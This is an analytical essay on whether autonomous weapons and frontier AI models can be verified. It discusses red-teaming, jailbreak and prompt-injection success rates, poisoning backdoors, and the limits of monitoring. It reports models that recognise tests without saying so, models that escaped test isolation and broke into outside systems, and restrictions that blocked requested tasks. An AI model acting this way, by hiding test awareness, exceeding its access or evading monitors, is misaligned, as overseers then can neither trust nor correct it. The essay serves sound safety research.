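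Suppose a supervised drone strikes the wrong object 3 per cent of the time and an autonomous one 1 per cent of the time. A rule requiring supervision would then cause three times as many wrong strikes. A performance standard would allow the better weapon and would also apply to supervised weapons, which a treaty on autonomy might not cover. The standard would also give developers a reason to make their systems harder to fool, whereas a state could meet a human-control rule by having a tired operator click to approve strikes.

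This is a good argument as long as the error rates remain the same in war. But the 1 per cent rate would come from tests, and the enemy might have an exploit that makes the autonomous drone strike the wrong object half the time. If the chance of this is 10 per cent, the expected error rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.9 per cent, nearly twice that of the supervised drone. The autonomous drone is the better choice only if the chance of such an exploit is below about 4 per cent, and ordinary tests can't show whether it is.

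A more useful standard would measure how hard the weapon is to attack. Regulators could give an independent team a working copy, a fixed budget and a month to find the most damaging exploit it could, then repeat the exercise after major updates. The directive and the Senate bill already call for testing against adaptive adversaries, but neither the directive nor the bill's published summary specifies how long the testers should search or how much access they should have. A weapon that survived might still fail against a better-funded enemy, but the result would be a better guide to its value in war than a score on ordinary pictures.

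States would also find it hard to check one another's compliance with a performance standard, since few would hand over a working copy of a weapon for testing. Human-control rules have a similar weakness, because whether a drone waits for approval can depend on a software setting. But compliance with these rules can be easier to check after an attack. The missing antenna on the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was good evidence that no operator was guiding it by radio at the end. Investigators would have had to recover the drone's software and attack it themselves to learn how often an enemy could have fooled it.

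## What this teaches about relying on advanced AI that cannot be verified

An independent team that spends a month attacking a weapon's software may find an exploit, but it can't prove that there are none. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have the same problem. Companies and governments already trust these models to write software, do research and operate computers with little supervision, so the military dispute may matter well beyond weapons.

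### Too little testing and no adequate test

A system is unverifiable if no available method can establish how it will behave on untested inputs. A system can be new without being unverifiable. The owner of a drone motor that has flown for only ten hours doesn't know how reliable it is, but could find out by flying it a few thousand more times, though this might be expensive.

No number of test flights would settle how the drone's classifier will respond to an enemy, because testers can't try every picture and nobody can reliably translate the classifier's internal numbers into rules. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer for a particular picture. This helps only a little, because dressing a Marine as a fir tree changes the picture too much for such a proof to apply.

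More testing can make a weapon worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that developers who keep adjusting a weapon to do well at one test site may make it do worse in places where they never field-tested it. They also fear that governments unsure what their AI weapons can do may seek a conflict to test them in. Combat is more realistic than an exercise, but it reveals only the exploits that one enemy has and chooses to use.

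Whether a system can be verified also depends on what is being claimed about it. A bank can check that a model has no connection to its payment system without understanding the model. If the bank connects the model, it can't verify that the model will never misuse the connection.

The argument for restricting autonomous weapons carries over to frontier models to the extent that five premises hold for them too:

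1. Good average performance can hide failures on inputs that an attacker chooses.
2. Copies of a model fail together.
3. People who review a model's work defer to it.
4. Similar models make the same mistakes, so one is a weak check on another.
5. Some faults appear only when the stakes are high.

### Resistance to misuse and hostile instructions

The first premise has the most evidence behind it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. The institute also found a large improvement in safeguards. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months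 later.

How much that improvement helps depends on how long repairs take. If a developer takes a week to fix each jailbreak and an expert then needs one working day to find the next, the model is exposed seven days out of every eight. Another fortyfold improvement would lengthen the search to about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, and cut the exposure to one day in eight. The improvement so far would discourage a casual user but hardly delay a state with a team of experts.

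Models that act on a user's behalf also have to resist prompt injections, or hidden instructions from an attacker. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3 per cent of the time. Despite this low success rate, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more resistant.

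The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 shows how repeated attempts help an attacker. The table compares the model's results on a prompt-injection test with the results expected if each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success.

| Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
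| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The model resisted more than a third of the attacks even after 100 attempts, but an owner who looked only at the first row would greatly overestimate its safety against a patient attacker. Developers have since released several generations of models, which may do better on the same test.

Safeguards also have to improve as models become more capable, because each failure can do more damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts might be good enough for a model that writes clumsy phishing emails, but not for one with those abilities.

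The contest also supports the second premise, since attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. A jailbreak can also work for anyone who uses the same model until the developer fixes it. However, copies of a language model behave less alike than identical drones flying past the same decoy, because their output is usually partly random and each copy has a different conversation or task. A flaw may therefore cause only a small share of copies to fail on any given day, unless an attacker sends them all the same hostile instructions.

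### Review when there is too much to read

The third premise is harder to judge. The Patriot crews and West Point cadets show when people defer to a machine's report, but each of their decisions concerned a single aircraft. A person who reviews a frontier model's work may have to judge days of programming, and there is much less evidence about how often such reviewers approve serious mistakes. The amount of material may hinder them more than misplaced trust does.

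Anthropic ran into this when it investigated its own models. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did.

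The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

That result is reassuring, but it relied on Claude to check Claude. If a model takes an unauthorised action without recognising that it is unauthorised, a similar model may make the same mistake when reading the transcript. Earlier studies of correlated errors make the fourth premise plausible here, although they mostly used exam questions rather than reviews of a model's conduct.

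Anthropic's first search, which also used AI, had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which led them to the fourth incident. The outside review so helped uncover a mistake before the reviewers had read anything.

Reviewers may also have less evidence to examine in future. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers can check it for signs of trouble. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their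 limits poorly understood.

### Models that recognise a test

The fifth premise rests on different grounds for frontier models than it does in war. An enemy keeps an exploit secret until using it matters most. Even without an enemy, problems could stay hidden until real use if a model behaved differently when it recognised a test. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

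A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so in what it writes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe Claude's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the original information. Before Claude Opus 4.6's release, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its answers didn't mention this.

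Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 per cent of high-stakes tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 300 tests, the developer has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognises nine tests in ten, only about 30 tests can reveal the fault, and the chance falls to 26 per cent. Running 3,000 tests would bring it back to about 95 per cent. But if the model recognises every test, no number of tests would reveal the fault.

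None of this shows that a frontier model has deliberately saved its worst behaviour for a crisis, but an attacker could plant a fault that stays hidden. In October 2025 Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 altered documents were enough to give language models of several sizes a backdoor. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. Still, the number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, so training a larger model on more data may not weaken the attack.

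### When the model is the source of the failure

When an army relies on an exploitable classifier, the threat comes from an enemy outside the system. The classifier has no goal that conflicts with its owner's, and it works as intended unless someone manipulates its input. A frontier model working as an agent can cause harm without an attacker, because it chooses a long series of actions and may choose ones its owner never wanted, a problem researchers call misalignment.

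OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal security tests in which the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, so the incident doesn't show how often a released model would behave this way.

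This difference makes some military precautions less useful. A force can hide its software from an enemy and limit his chances to practise against it, hoping he never finds an exploit, but a developer can't keep a model away from its own weaknesses. Updates may also help less, because retraining a model the same way may reproduce the tendency that caused the trouble.

The developer, however, can run the model millions of times, examine its internal activity and change its training, while a general can do none of this to an opposing army. The developer also has no reason yet to assume that the model is as purposeful an opponent as a rival state. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents involving Claude partly to poor operational security and identifies two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions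 in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with those faults can do serious damage without being an enemy that waits for the best moment to strike.

Both dangers can occur together. If a model tends to pursue a narrow task regardless of the consequences, an attacker who can insert a hostile instruction may only need to give it the wrong task.

### Whether users can withdraw the system or wait

Many civilian uses of AI are more forgiving than a weapon, because nobody can recall a missile that has hit a bus. A developer can switch off a faulty online service within minutes, and if a model gives a student a wrong answer, another source can correct it the next day.

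Withdrawing a model becomes less useful once it can act. Switching Claude off would not have undone its break-ins, and a developer can't retrieve a model that people have downloaded. Withdrawal also becomes harder once users depend on the model. A hospital that has laid off its schedulers may have to keep using a model it no longer trusts, much as a force without a substitute would have to keep flying its drones.

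Civilian users can also wait more easily, because delay does not expose them to attack by an enemy. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what they can learn in the meantime. Suppose an insurance company would gain 1 unit of value a month from a model, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a hidden fault that would lose the company 500 units. Six months of testing would find such a fault 60 per cent of the time. By waiting, the company would forgo 6 units and prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 500 = 15, so it should wait. If the fault would lose it only 100 units, waiting would prevent an average loss of only 3, so the company should start now.

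Delay helps when a system just needs more testing, but if no available test can find the fault, those six months only postpone the same risk. The company would do better to keep the model away from anything that could cost 500, or to wait only if it expects better methods soon.

Waiting can also become harder with time. ARI argues that Congress will find it harder to add safeguards later, because military programmes gain political supporters and forces reorganise around the equipment they have. A business that rebuilds its work around a model could also find safeguards harder to add, even if it never decided to rely on the model strategically.

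### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who should decide whether a model is reliable enough for war. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes the collapse of their $200 million contract. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human involvement.

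Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. If developers could show that models were reliable, its objection to autonomous weapons would weaken, but its objection to surveillance would not.

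After months of negotiation, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. He and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives for ideological reasons, which it denied. The Pentagon also worried that restrictions in Claude might stop it from working in the middle of an operation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that these restrictions had more than once prevented Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation that was already under way.

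Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to punish Anthropic's unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

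On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of an essential contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulation. It took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", and held that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering seeking further review.

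Anthropic feared that an unverifiable model would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that one would refuse when it was needed. Both fears are reasonable. A restriction that wrongly blocks a task could affect every unit that uses the model, and an enemy might learn to trigger it by planting text in documents the model processes. Buying a model without such restrictions would reduce that danger, but the replacement would be no better at telling a bus from a missile launcher.

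The rulings concerned the government's powers and motives, not whether any model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. A promise to use a model only for lawful purposes doesn't settle that question either, because a commander can lawfully send a drone to attack tanks and still kill bus passengers if an enemy has fooled the drone's software.

### Safety cases

If nobody can verify a system, its owner can still write down why they think it is safe enough and let others look for flaws. Engineers call such a document a safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI describes it as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. The company thinks structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

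OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An aircraft engineer can use measurements of how a metal weakens to predict how the next wing will behave, but an AI developer has much less reason to assume that the next model will behave like the last one.

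OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards at each stage from research to release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Such layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose alignment tests, containment and monitoring would each miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If they failed independently, all three would miss it once in 1,000 times. If there were also a 2 per cent chance that a single cause would defeat all three, such as the model's ability to mislead testers and monitors, they would all miss it about once in 50 times. A good safety case would have to give reasons why such a cause is unlikely, and those reasons would be among the hardest to test.

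*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West, is more critical, arguing that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering and removed much of their meaning. Engineers normally begin with a limit on acceptable harm that society has set through democratic institutions, then try to show that a system stays within it. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it.

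AI companies' own risk assessments illustrate the criticism. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that unauthorised actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. A government with a numerical limit on acceptable deaths couldn't tell from either rating whether the models were within it. But if the models can't be verified, a precise number could be more misleading than a vague word.

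Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard for AI safety, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to approve a system just because it makes fewer errors than a person. But it doesn't justify ignoring human performance altogether, because a commander choosing between a machine and a tired analyst needs to know how often the analyst is wrong.

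Outside reviewers can make a safety argument more credible, depending on what they see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided an unredacted report and other materials, and METR judged that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the developer's argument can find gaps in its logic but has little means of checking the evidence behind it, much like an operator who sees only the picture that fooled the machine.

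ARI proposes that before awarding a weapons contract, the Pentagon require evidence of robustness, human oversight and other qualities, along with a standard document listing the system's tests, training data and known failures. These requirements would help buyers compare products and reject bad ones, but the document can't list failures that only an enemy knows about.

### Looking inside the model

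Interpretability researchers try to translate a model's internal numbers into rules that people understand. If they succeeded, they could in principle look for a dangerous rule without having to find the input that triggers it, which tests can't do. But the field's leading teams have become less ambitious. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully understanding how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change in their team at Google DeepMind. Anyone planning to rely on advanced AI in the next few years shouldn't count on a complete explanation of how it works.

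Partial explanations can still be useful. Anthropic uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text to investigate misbehaviour and monitor models in use, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training method rewards descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being faithful or easy to interpret, so they checked their findings with other methods.

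A monitor that reads a model's internal activity works best as a second source of evidence, since it may reveal something that the model's written answers leave out. But somebody has to act on its alarms, and when harmful actions are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a model takes one seriously harmful action in every 100,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of them while raising a false alarm on one harmless task in 1,000. In ten million tasks it would catch 80 of the 100 harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 125 for every real one. Reviewers would need the time and patience to take every alarm seriously.
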